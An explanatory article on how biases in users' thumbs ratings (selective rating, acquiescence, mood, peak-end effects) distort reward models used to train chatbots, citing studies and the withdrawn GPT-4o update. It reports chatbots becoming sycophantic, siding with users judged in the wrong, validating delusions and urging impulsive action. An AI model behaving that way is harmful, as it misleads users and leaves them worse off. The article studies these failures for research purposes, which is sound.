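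The epidemiologists' method fails if recruitment depends on the suspected cause as well as the disease. If smokers with lung cancer were more likely to join a study than non-smokers with lung cancer, while healthy smokers and non-smokers joined at equal rates, smoking would look more dangerous than it is. For a reward model, the answer's features correspond to smoking. If a feature changes e₁/e₀, the reward model raises or lowers its scores for answers with that feature for reasons unrelated to satisfaction.

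The ratio can safely vary between conversations, though, as long as it is the same for all answers within one. Suppose people who ask for code are quicker to complain than people who ask for poems. The reward model will then score all code too low. But during training the chatbot only chooses between possible answers to the same prompt, and lowering all their scores equally doesn't change which one scores highest.

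This protection depends on how the developer uses the score. Nie and colleagues kept an answer for training only if its score cleared a fixed threshold. If dissatisfied users rate five times as often and the threshold is a predicted thumbs-up share of 50%, an answer has to satisfy more than 83% of users to pass. Converting log-odds into probabilities also changes the distances between scores. With the same difference in rating rates, two answers that satisfy 90% and 80% of users have thumbs-up shares 20 points apart. If satisfied users were instead five times as likely to rate, the gap would be less than three points. A developer who adds this probability to other rewards would give user satisfaction more or less influence than intended.

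### A worse answer with a better score

Suppose a prompt has two answers. Answer A is the one from the opening example, which satisfies 80% of users but draws ratings mostly from the dissatisfied. Answer B satisfies only 70%, but satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate it. B's thumbs-up share is therefore an accurate 70%, while A, the better answer, gets 44%.

A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B. Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, equally often, and the penalty weight β from the training formula is 1. The best policy would write A 63% of the time if the reward were the true log-odds of satisfaction, but 26% of the time if the reward were the log-odds from the ratings. A smaller β would push the chatbot further towards B.

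The order of A and B reverses only if e₁/e₀ is at least 1.7 times as high for B as for A. A smaller difference is enough when the answers are closer in quality. If two answers satisfy 80% and 78% of users, a 13% difference in the ratio reverses their order. A chatbot's candidate answers to one prompt are often about equally good, so fairly small differences in who rates them could decide which one ranks highest.

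Users may be more likely to rate some answers than others. Code that crashes on the first run gives a dissatisfied user an immediate reason to press thumbs-down, whereas a person who gets a mediocre travel plan may just ask someone else. An apologetic tone might discourage a thumbs-down without making the user any happier. Training would then favour features that keep dissatisfied users from rating or prompt satisfied users to rate. The problem grows as a developer samples more answers before choosing the one with the highest score, because this also selects for answers whose scores are too high.

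### Counting silence as a thumbs-down

Both Meta teams' classifiers counted an unrated answer as a negative. If users rate honestly, the product that such a model estimates is

P(Y = 1 | x, a) × e₁(x, a).

How often dissatisfied users rate no longer matters, because a thumbs-down and no rating now count the same, but the result still depends on whether satisfied users rate some answers more often than others. The table compares the two methods at two possible rating rates for answer B.

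| | Answer A | Answer B, rated by 1% | Answer B, rated by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Thumbs up among rated answers | 44% | 70% | 70% |
| Thumbs up among all answers | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Counting silence as a negative puts the two answers in the right order if 1% of users rate B, but makes B appear almost twice as good as A if 2% do. It also takes less variation to reverse the order with this method. B overtakes A once its satisfied users are 14% more likely to rate than A's, whereas with rated answers alone, e₁/e₀ has to differ by 71% between the two answers. Penalizing thumbs down doesn't solve the problem, because 1% of all A's users give a thumbs down and at most 0.6% of B's do, even though more users disliked B.

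Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tested this kind of labelling on three public datasets with known preferences. They simulated users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked, and at different rates for different answers. A reward model that treated every answer without a reaction as a negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true preferences. A model that separately estimated how satisfied users were and how likely they were to react explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

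These figures partly reflect scores that are too low across the board, which wouldn't change how answers rank. But the rankings seem to have suffered too. When Wang and colleagues trained chatbots on one of the datasets, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 on the HarmBench safety test with the simple labels and 0.93 with the corrected reward. The gap between the reward models also grew as reactions became rarer. Even in the hardest setting, though, simulated users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, far more often than people rate real chatbots.

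### When an A/B test cancels the bias

An A/B test removes many of these problems, because both versions have similar users, the same buttons and the same test period. If satisfied users rate 1% of answers in both groups, and satisfaction rises from 80% to 84%, the thumbs-up rate rises from 0.80% to 0.84%. Both are increases of 5%, so the test gives the right relative improvement even though nobody knows the rating propensity. If the test instead compares the thumbs-up share among rated answers, the difference in log-odds is correct as long as e₁/e₀ is the same for both versions, but the difference in percentage points generally isn't.

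However, the new version may change how readily users rate. A friendlier chatbot could get more thumbs up from people who were already satisfied. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, the rate at which users gave hearts rose by 28%. If only satisfied users give hearts and more than 78% were satisfied before, satisfaction can't have risen by 28% without exceeding 100%, so at least part of the increase would have to come from users clicking more readily. Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's average scores and the rates of hearts for ten chatbot versions in live tests. The reward model therefore predicts clicks well, but a version that made users click more readily would raise both its score and its rate of hearts.

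The test can even pick the wrong version when every user's rating habits stay the same. Suppose that half of all requests are for stories and half for recipes, and that satisfied users rate 3% of stories and 1% of recipes. The old version satisfies 70% of users in both groups. The new one satisfies 80% of those who want stories but only 55% of those who want recipes, so overall satisfaction falls to 67.5%. But the thumbs-up rate rises from 1.4% to about 1.48%, because satisfied users rate stories three times as often as recipes. Comparing the versions separately on each type of request would expose the mistake, but only if the developer knows which differences between requests affect how often people rate.

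## Do ratings reward agreement instead of quality?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that all users rate answers honestly, but people don't always answer surveys honestly. One of the best-documented habits of survey respondents is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the question's content. A chatbot user with this habit would give almost any answer a thumbs-up.

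Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. Ratings can reward it even when they accurately reflect users' satisfaction. For example, a user may press thumbs-up because they are pleased that the chatbot took their side in a quarrel. In the earlier notation, F equals Y, so there is no measurement error, but Y, the user's satisfaction, is higher for the worse answer.

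The two tendencies also affect training differently. A chatbot can learn to write the answers preferred by users who like agreement, but users who say yes to everything approve of good and bad answers alike, so their ratings don't favor any kind of answer.

### The habit of saying yes

Survey researchers detect acquiescence by giving randomly chosen groups opposite versions of a statement. In an example from Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, one group is told that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other that they rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with "usually" should equal the share disagreeing with "rarely". (The match is only approximate, since someone who thinks doctors do this half the time could reject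 both statements.)

According to Saris and colleagues, more than a hundred studies have found that some respondents agree with almost any assertion. They list three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people may have an agreeable personality and want to avoid friction. Others may assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they see as having higher status. Respondents may also be saving effort. People tend to look for reasons a statement is true before looking for reasons it is false, so someone who stops thinking early is likely to agree.

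Saris and colleagues studied how much information agree/disagree questions lose compared with item-specific questions, which offer answers on the scale the researcher cares about, such as "never" to "always". In the European Social Survey, which interviews people in their homes, respondents in 14 countries answered three questions about doctors on a frequency scale. About an hour later, randomly chosen groups, usually of more than 500 people per country, answered them again by agreeing or disagreeing with statements containing "usually" or "rarely".

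To separate opinions from the effects of the format, they used the model

Y = hT + e and T = vF + mM,

where, in this model only, Y is the recorded answer, F the person's opinion, M the effect of the question format and e random error. T is what remains of the answer once random error is removed. If all variables except e are standardised, h²v² is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself. For the question about discussing treatment, this share averaged 74% with the frequency scale, 37% with the "usually" statement and 20% with the "rarely" statement. The pattern was similar for a question about whether family doctors treat patients as equals, but not for one about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients. All formats did poorly on that one, probably because respondents didn't know the answer.

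Acquiescence could explain much of the loss, but Saris and colleagues acknowledge that other habits tied to the format could too. In a second experiment, people in ten countries described their jobs. Their opinions accounted for about 60% of the variation in their answers when they judged whether statements were true, and about 80% when they answered direct questions. This time nearly all the loss came from random error, with little sign that the format consistently tilted answers, so a poor question format can add noise without making people more likely to agree.

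Comparing answers to opposite wordings of the same claim shows how strongly people tend to agree regardless of content. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, re-analysed and repeated a December 2020 experiment about true and false political rumours. Respondents saw either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, and answered true, false or not sure. Measured belief in the original claims was about 15 percentage points higher when respondents expressed it by answering "true" to the claim than by answering "false" to its negation. Surveys that only ask people whether they agree with a conspiracy theory can therefore overstate how many people believe it.

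Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025. The gap was 12 points among 2,193 people on the original survey platform, but only 5 points among 3,036 people on a panel with better-quality respondents. They also asked about a rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. On the original platform, people who reported a postgraduate degree were nearly 25 points more likely to endorse the rumour under one wording than under the other. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. Cruz and colleagues concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the puzzling link between education and acquiescence, and that attention checks alone didn't remove it.

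If acquiescence raises reported belief under one wording as much as it lowers it under the other, each version would be off by half the gap between them, which is about 2.5 points on the better panel and 6 to 7 points on the original platform.

### Nobody has to press a thumb

Neither Saris and colleagues nor Cruz and colleagues tested chatbot ratings, so we can only infer from the likely causes of acquiescence how much it affects thumbs ratings. Those causes suggest that the effect is weak, because users aren't given a statement to agree with. The two buttons also usually sit side by side and take equal effort to press, and users can ignore both.

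Saving effort would therefore affect surveys and chatbot ratings differently. A survey respondent who wants to finish quickly still has to choose an answer, and agreeing is easy. A chatbot user who can't be bothered does nothing, which leaves a missing rating rather than a false thumbs-up. If survey respondents are paid for finishing, they also have a reason to keep going when they are inattentive, which chatbot users lack. If the survey results apply to thumbs ratings at all, the 5-point gap is probably a better guide than the 12-point one.

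Politeness could still affect ratings when people are rating a chatbot, since the hearts that Meta AI users left with their goodbyes look more like courtesy than a judgment of the last message. But a polite user who dislikes an answer can avoid giving offence by leaving it unrated. If agreeableness is a stable trait, some users may press thumbs-up on everything, and this pattern would not be visible in records without user identities.

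The survey mechanism could return if the app interrupts the user with a pop-up asking "Was this answer helpful?" The user now has a yes-or-no question and an obstacle to get rid of, and "yes" may be the quickest way past it. A company could test for this by randomly asking some users whether the answer was helpful and others whether it was unhelpful. Suppose a share c of users say yes without considering the question, and the rest answer honestly. If p is the share who found the answer helpful, then

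share saying yes to "helpful" = c + (1 − c)p,

share saying yes to "unhelpful" = c + (1 − c)(1 − p).

The share of users who say yes to "helpful" and the share who say yes to "unhelpful" add up to 1 + c, where c is the share who say yes automatically. If 73% said yes to "helpful" and 37% to "unhelpful", the sum would be 110%, so 10% of users would be saying yes automatically and the true share of helpful answers would be 70%.

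Like selective rating, automatic approval does little harm to the ranking of answers if it affects all of them equally. With c at 10%, an answer that 80% of users find helpful would get 82% yes ratings, and one that 70% find helpful would get 73%. Automatic approval can distort the ranking when some answers make users more likely to say yes automatically, for example because they are too long to read.

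### Taking the user's side

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines models that give answers people rate highly instead of true ones. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, cite it in their study of the rated Claude conversations. Much of the early research on sycophancy concerned factual claims, where researchers can check whether the model has agreed with something false.

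Personal advice is harder to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can flatter users while contradicting them, which it calls social sycophancy. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it rejects the user's statement but approves of the user. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models available in 2025 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

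Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the forum, judged it wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their actions. Participants then rated the reply or conversation. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

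| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source of reply varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

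People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends. In their letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Participants don't seem to have noticed that they were being flattered. In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In the first experiment, half the replies were written in the warm, casual style of a close friend and half in a neutral style, and the style had no significant effect on how participants rated the quality. Training a chatbot to sound less gushing might therefore leave most of the preference for approving replies in place.

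All participants were asked for a rating, so the preference for approval can't have come from selective rating. Reweighting thumbs data to represent the users who didn't click wouldn't remove this preference, because it would remain even if every user rated every answer.

However, the experiments don't show how much people like approval compared with a balanced answer. The disapproving chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done, so some of the difference may come from people disliking being scolded. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply for comparison, but found that participants often read neutrality as mild approval.

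We also can't tell from the live experiment how often the disapproving chatbot was wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved reasonably and would have been right to give an unfair verdict a low rating. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because a large group of outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants still preferred approval. But those participants were judging someone else's behaviour, so they had less reason to want to hear that it was fine.

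The participants used seven-point scales, not thumbs, but a rough calculation suggests how large the effect on thumbs might be. The confidence interval from the live experiment implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference of 0.46 points is about a third of a standard deviation. If 70% of users would give a thumbs-up to an answer that disapproves of them, about 80% would give one to an answer that approves, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve and that users press thumbs-up when their opinion of an answer passes some threshold. This ten-percentage-point advantage is as large as the gap in quality between answers A and B in the previous section.

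Training can magnify the effect of users' preference for approval. Suppose the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs-up and the starting model approves and disapproves equally often. With the penalty weight β at 1, the trained chatbot would approve 63% of the time. With β at 0.2, it would approve 94% of the time, even though users' preference is the same in both cases.

### When users approve of disempowering conversations

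The thumbs data from Claude show whether something similar happens outside an experiment. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find conversations that might weaken a user's grip on their own life, which they call disempowerment potential. They looked for three kinds:

- The AI could distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user hands moral judgments to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
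- The user hands over actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

Claude models rated each conversation's potential of each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human labels, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a moderate rating for a conversation that a person labeled mild, and Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations rated moderate or higher.

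For all three kinds, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just because people who ask about relationships, say, rate more generously than people who ask about code.

The results were more mixed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already occurred. The share of thumbs up was again above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. The signs of this second kind of harm included regret, with users writing things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition, so the lower ratings aren't surprising.

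The contrast suggests that thumbs can detect harm when users recognize it while still in the conversation. A user who regrets a message a week later may never return to that conversation, and one who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain. In a separate random sample of Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

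Disempowerment potential is broader than sycophancy. In the December sample, Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by validating what they already believed, sometimes responding to claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". But when users handed over their actions, Claude mostly wrote complete scripts for them to use. A user who asks for a finished message may be pleased just to get one, without any flattery. The high ratings for those conversations therefore don't show that users were rewarding agreement.

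Sharma and colleagues point out two limits of the comparison. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which response the user liked. There is also no record of how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone who asks Claude to confirm a theory might have rated a gentle challenge just as highly. People who seek reassurance may also rate generously in general, or may leave without rating when they don't get it. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude only that users would probably have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed the problem and disliked it.

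Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned which participants received approving answers, but they didn't collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues had real ratings of this kind for Claude's answers, but couldn't control what Claude wrote or who rated it. Both studies found higher ratings for answers that could leave the user worse off. Because their weaknesses differ, it is harder to attribute the result to the weaknesses of either study.

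### Does a reward model learn the preference?

Users' approval affects training only if the reward model learns what they approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, their term for a reward model trained on human preferences. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and another Claude model classified each response as disempowering or not. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N responses the preference model scores highest. A larger N makes the result depend more on the preference model's scores.

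Two artificial preference models served as reference points. One always chose a disempowering response if there was one, and the other always avoided one if possible. If half of responses are disempowering and each model chooses from four (N = 4), the first would choose a disempowering response about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) and the second about 6% (0.5⁴). As N increased, the standard preference model kept choosing disempowering responses at close to the starting rate, so it neither substantially encouraged nor discouraged them.

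This result is better than one would expect from the thumbs data, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. But they didn't test a reward model trained on user clicks, so the result doesn't show that thumbs are harmless. The prompts were also artificial, and the classifier sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference, which would make a real preference harder to detect. A flat average could also hide strong but opposite preferences on different prompts.

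A neutral preference model does not solve the problem either. It leaves disempowering responses as common as they were in the starting model, and it does not counteract any other reward a developer adds that favours them. Thumbs data could be such a reward. OpenAI had used it in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy.

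## Does the user's mood change the rating?

A user in a bad mood may press thumbs-down on an answer they would have liked the day before. Such a rating contains measurement error because it partly reflects a feeling that the answer didn't cause. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, though mostly by asking people about their lives rather than about chatbots.

The best-known experiment relied on the weather. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall running it two decades earlier at the University of Illinois. An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned students and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Some got the call on the first two sunny days of spring, others several days into a spell of low cloud and rain. Students reported more satisfaction on the sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer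 first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?"

In a companion experiment, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The researchers told some of them that earlier students had felt tense and depressed in that room. Students who had described a sad event judged their lives less harshly if they could blame the room for how they felt. In both experiments, such an explanation changed the judgments only of people in a bad mood.

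Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge something by asking themselves, often without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" They then take whatever they happen to feel as a response to it. The students who blamed the room had just described a sad event in detail, so their memories were as fresh as anyone's, but they no longer took the feeling as information about their lives. This counts against a rival theory, which held that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind and that people judge their lives by those memories.

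People mistake the cause of a mood more easily than the cause of an emotion, because an angry person usually knows what they are angry about, while a person in a bad mood may not know what caused it. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into general irritation. If so, a programmer who is furious about a broken build may be less likely to give the chatbot a low rating because of it than one who is still irritable an hour later.

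### How large is the effect?

The original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), reports on 61 students in the laboratory and 84 interviews. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) points out that the weather effect was enormous, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. On the same scale, people who married in the past year differ from people who lost a spouse by about 1.5 points.

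*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews the attempts to repeat such results. Early experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per group and typically found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. These effects are at least as large as those that mood-changing procedures usually have on mood itself. It is hard to see how a procedure could change life satisfaction, through mood, more than it changes mood.

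Lucas and Lawless (2013) studied nearly a million Americans and found no systematic effect of the weather on life satisfaction. According to Simonsohn, they also found no larger effect on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of mood and life satisfaction, each with five to ten times as many people as the original. Lucas reports that the combined effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the earlier average.

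In an email that Simonsohn describes, Schwarz objected that the 1983 paper was about people misreading their mood, not about weather, and that the large surveys never measured mood. This is a fair objection to the weather studies, since weather barely changes most people's mood, but it is weaker against the nine tests. At least one large survey did find an effect. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports on a Chinese study by Liu, Zhang and Zhao in which nearly 30,000 people were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview made no difference, as one would expect if the result was real.

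The theory may well be right, as Simonsohn stresses, but the effect on judgments of life satisfaction is small (0.15 standard deviations). Suppose mood had the same effect on thumbs ratings, and opinions again followed a bell curve. If 70% of users in a bad mood would give an answer a thumbs-up, about 75% of users in a good mood would.

We can only guess whether that figure applies to chatbots. People know much more about their own lives than about a chatbot's answer they have just read, so a passing mood may have more effect on how they rate the answer. Mood may also matter more when users have little else to judge by, as with a poem, than when they can run code to see whether it works.

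Mood can also push a rating the other way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on feelings and judgment, describes an experiment in which a pleasant room raised people's ratings of their lives but lowered their ratings of their own housing, presumably because their housing seemed worse by comparison. In another experiment, people liked funny film clips more after a film that had put them in a bad mood. Similarly, a user might give an adequate answer a thumbs-up because the previous three were useless.

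### Rain and reviews

Reviews of restaurants and hotels are closer to thumbs data, because customers volunteer them about a particular product. Grabmeier (2019), in *Was the restaurant really that bad*, reports on a study of comment cards from 32 Florida restaurants. The odds of a very negative comment rather than a very positive one were 2.9 times as high on rainy days. Pacific Standard's *Does That Restaurant Rate 4 Stars?* describes an analysis of 1.1 million online reviews that found lower ratings on days with rain or snow.

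However, rain can also make the meal itself worse, because guests arrive wet, the terrace closes and everyone crowds inside. Brandes and Dover's *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* reduced this problem by looking at the weather where hotel guests were when they wrote their reviews, after the stay was over. It also accounted for the weather during the stay. According to Hebrew University's *Rainy days make us meaner online reviewers*, the data covered 12 years, 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews. On rainy days people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and the ratings were 0.1 points lower.

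Bad weather thus affected both who rated and what they said. The extra reviewers are unlikely to explain the whole drop in ratings. They wrote about 6% of rainy-day reviews, so they would have had to rate the hotels about 1.6 points lower than everyone else to lower the average by 0.1. *How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior* (2021) matched reviews with hourly weather and also found lower ratings in reviews written while it was raining.

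The drop of 0.1 points fits the small effects in the replications better than the large effects from 1983. The Florida figure looks much larger, partly because it compares only the extreme comments and partly because rain may have made the restaurants worse.

### Moods and chatbot ratings

No published experiment seems to have changed people's moods and then recorded their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a language model's answers. The nearest evidence comes from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built "socialbots" that chat with owners of Alexa devices. Alexa asked for a rating from 1 to 5 after each chat. Users could decline, but a far larger share of them gave ratings than is usual with thumbs buttons. For one competitor, *Sounding Board* (2018), users rated 43% of conversations that lasted at least three turns.

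The socialbot in *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) began by asking users how they were doing. Users whose replies the software classed as "great" later rated the conversation an average of 1.4 points higher than users it classed as unhappy. Ratings of Sounding Board had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on the same scale, so the gap is about one standard deviation, nearly seven times what Yap and colleagues found.

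Mood probably didn't cause all of it. Extraverted users gave Sounding Board higher ratings (a correlation of 0.2), and they may also be quicker to say that they feel great. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) mentions a similar tendency among agreeable people. The bot may also have suited unhappy users less, since its builders had designed it for light conversation. And Alexa asked users "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", wording that practically invites people to consult their feelings and that a thumbs button doesn't have.

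A more detailed study of the same competition found a weaker link. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, had at least three people listen to each thing a user said in 952 conversations and judge how positive it sounded. The average for a conversation had a correlation of 0.26 with the user's final rating, or about 7% of the variation in ratings. Some of that link must come from users reacting to what the bot said. The listeners' guesses of the rating itself had a slightly lower correlation, 0.22. Much of what determined a rating was therefore inaudible to an outsider, whether mood, taste or what the user had hoped for.

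In 32 cases, users of Google's coding assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and also wrote a positive or negative follow-up prompt, and the two tended to agree. But Nam and colleagues warn that stress and personality also influence how people write to a chatbot, so this agreement doesn't show whether an unhappy user was reacting to a bad answer or was already in a bad mood.

### When mood averages out

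Mood does little damage if it strikes at random. Suppose it flips a share e of all ratings, turning thumbs up into thumbs down and the reverse, whatever the answer. If a share p of raters liked the answer, the share of thumbs up is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If mood flips a fraction e of ratings, it multiplies the gap between any two answers by 1 − 2e, but the better-liked answer still scores higher as long as e is below one half. With e at 10%, an answer that 80% of raters like gets 74% thumbs up and one that 70% like gets 66%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 8. The result is similar if bad moods have a stronger effect than good ones. If 15% of satisfied raters press thumbs-down because of their mood and 5% of dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up, the two answers get 69% and 61%, which is still a gap of 8 points.

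To detect the smaller gap equally reliably, the developer needs about 56% more ratings (1/0.8²). More data can solve the problem of random mood, unlike that of selective rating. Nie and colleagues call the signals from Meta's users "inherently noisy" even after extensive filtering. If all the noise were random in this way, it would only make training less efficient.

Moods also follow the calendar, since holidays and bad news affect many users at once. An A/B test is safe from this, but a comparison between a version released in June and one released in December isn't. (The season can't explain much of the rise in Claude's share of thumbs up, since the share also rose from one November to the next.)

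### When the reward model learns the mood

Mood becomes a bias when it goes along with something the reward model can see. Let the log-odds of a thumbs up be

s(x, a) + m(x),

where s is the effect of answer a in conversation x and m is the effect of the mood the user was already in. People asking about tax returns may be grumpier than people asking for poems, so m is lower for tax. The reward model will then score all answers about tax lower. As with selective rating, that doesn't change which answer to the same prompt ranks highest.

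However, the reward model must first separate the conversation's effect on a rating from the answer's effect. When paid annotators rank answers to the same prompt, their mood has little effect on the comparison. Users who give thumbs ratings normally see only one answer to each prompt, and most conversations with any rating have only one or two. A second rating doesn't help much because it applies to a later answer to a different prompt, and the user's mood may have changed in between.

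The reward model must therefore compare answers across conversations, and chatbots write differently to different users. In the following invented example, a chatbot apologises more often to frustrated users. Apologies don't affect the rating, but frustrated users give fewer thumbs up whatever the chatbot writes.

| | Rated answers with an apology | Rated answers without | Thumbs up, with or without an apology |
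|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated users | 600 | 400 | 55% |
| Cheerful users | 100 | 900 | 85% |
| Thumbs up, all users | 59% | 76% | |

Apologies seem to lower the chatbot's rating by almost 17 points, although they have no effect on it. A reward model that reads the whole conversation could avoid this mistake by comparing answers to equally frustrated users, but only if the frustration shows in the text. Suppose it recognises half of the frustrated users, and these are as likely as the other frustrated users to have received an apology. In the conversations where it detects no frustration, 62.5% of answers with an apology get a thumbs up, compared with 79.5% of those without, so the false penalty there is still 17 points.

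Training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to stop doing things it does mostly for unhappy users, such as apologising or admitting a mistake. Those users might lose the most. Liao and Yan (2023), in *Let's Chat If You Are Unhappy*, compared an empathetic student-advising chatbot with one that showed no empathy. Empathy improved people's opinion of the chatbot's performance, most of all among people with negative emotions.

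An answer can also change the mood in which the user rates it. In an experiment described in *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014), people chatted with bots that had a positive, neutral or negative emotional style. The style strongly affected the changes people reported in their own feelings, and had a smaller effect on how realistic and coherent they found the conversation. In the formula, m then depends on a as well as x, so it no longer cancels even between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model will score a cheerful answer higher because of the good mood it produces. The developer of a companion chatbot may want that, but it gives a chatbot that explains contracts an incentive to put cheerfulness ahead of clarity.

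### The last exchange

People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and to pay little attention to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end effect. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996, cited by Lucas) found it in patients who reported their pain during uncomfortable medical procedures and later rated the whole experience.

Alexa Prize ratings may show something similar. Users gave one rating for the whole conversation, and *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no relationship between that rating and the conversation's length. Larionov and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings of their socialbot and then gave it only half of each conversation. Its typical error was 1.24 points with the second half and 1.44 with the first. But they note that the comparison is imperfect, because the opening was more scripted and a breakdown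 that makes the user quit always comes at the end.

They also found that conversations ending with a friendly goodbye script were rated 11% higher than conversations that Amazon's software cut off at once. They attribute the difference to the script because the conversations seemed otherwise similar. However, they didn't assign the endings at random. Amazon's software ended a conversation when it recognised that the user wanted to stop, so the users it cut off may have been blunter or more fed up than those who reached the goodbye.

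A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, but users may be rating the whole conversation. On Meta's chatbots, positive reactions are concentrated at the friendly endings of conversations and correlate with the sentiment of earlier messages. If a user gives a thumbs-up at the end of a useful hour-long conversation, the rating is unlikely to reflect a false statement made near the beginning.

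## What happened when models were trained on user ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the best-known failure of training on user ratings, but the effect of the ratings is unclear because OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time. Meta has published a test in which only the weight of the ratings changed.

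### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

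The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. It didn't attribute any specific effect to the newer data.

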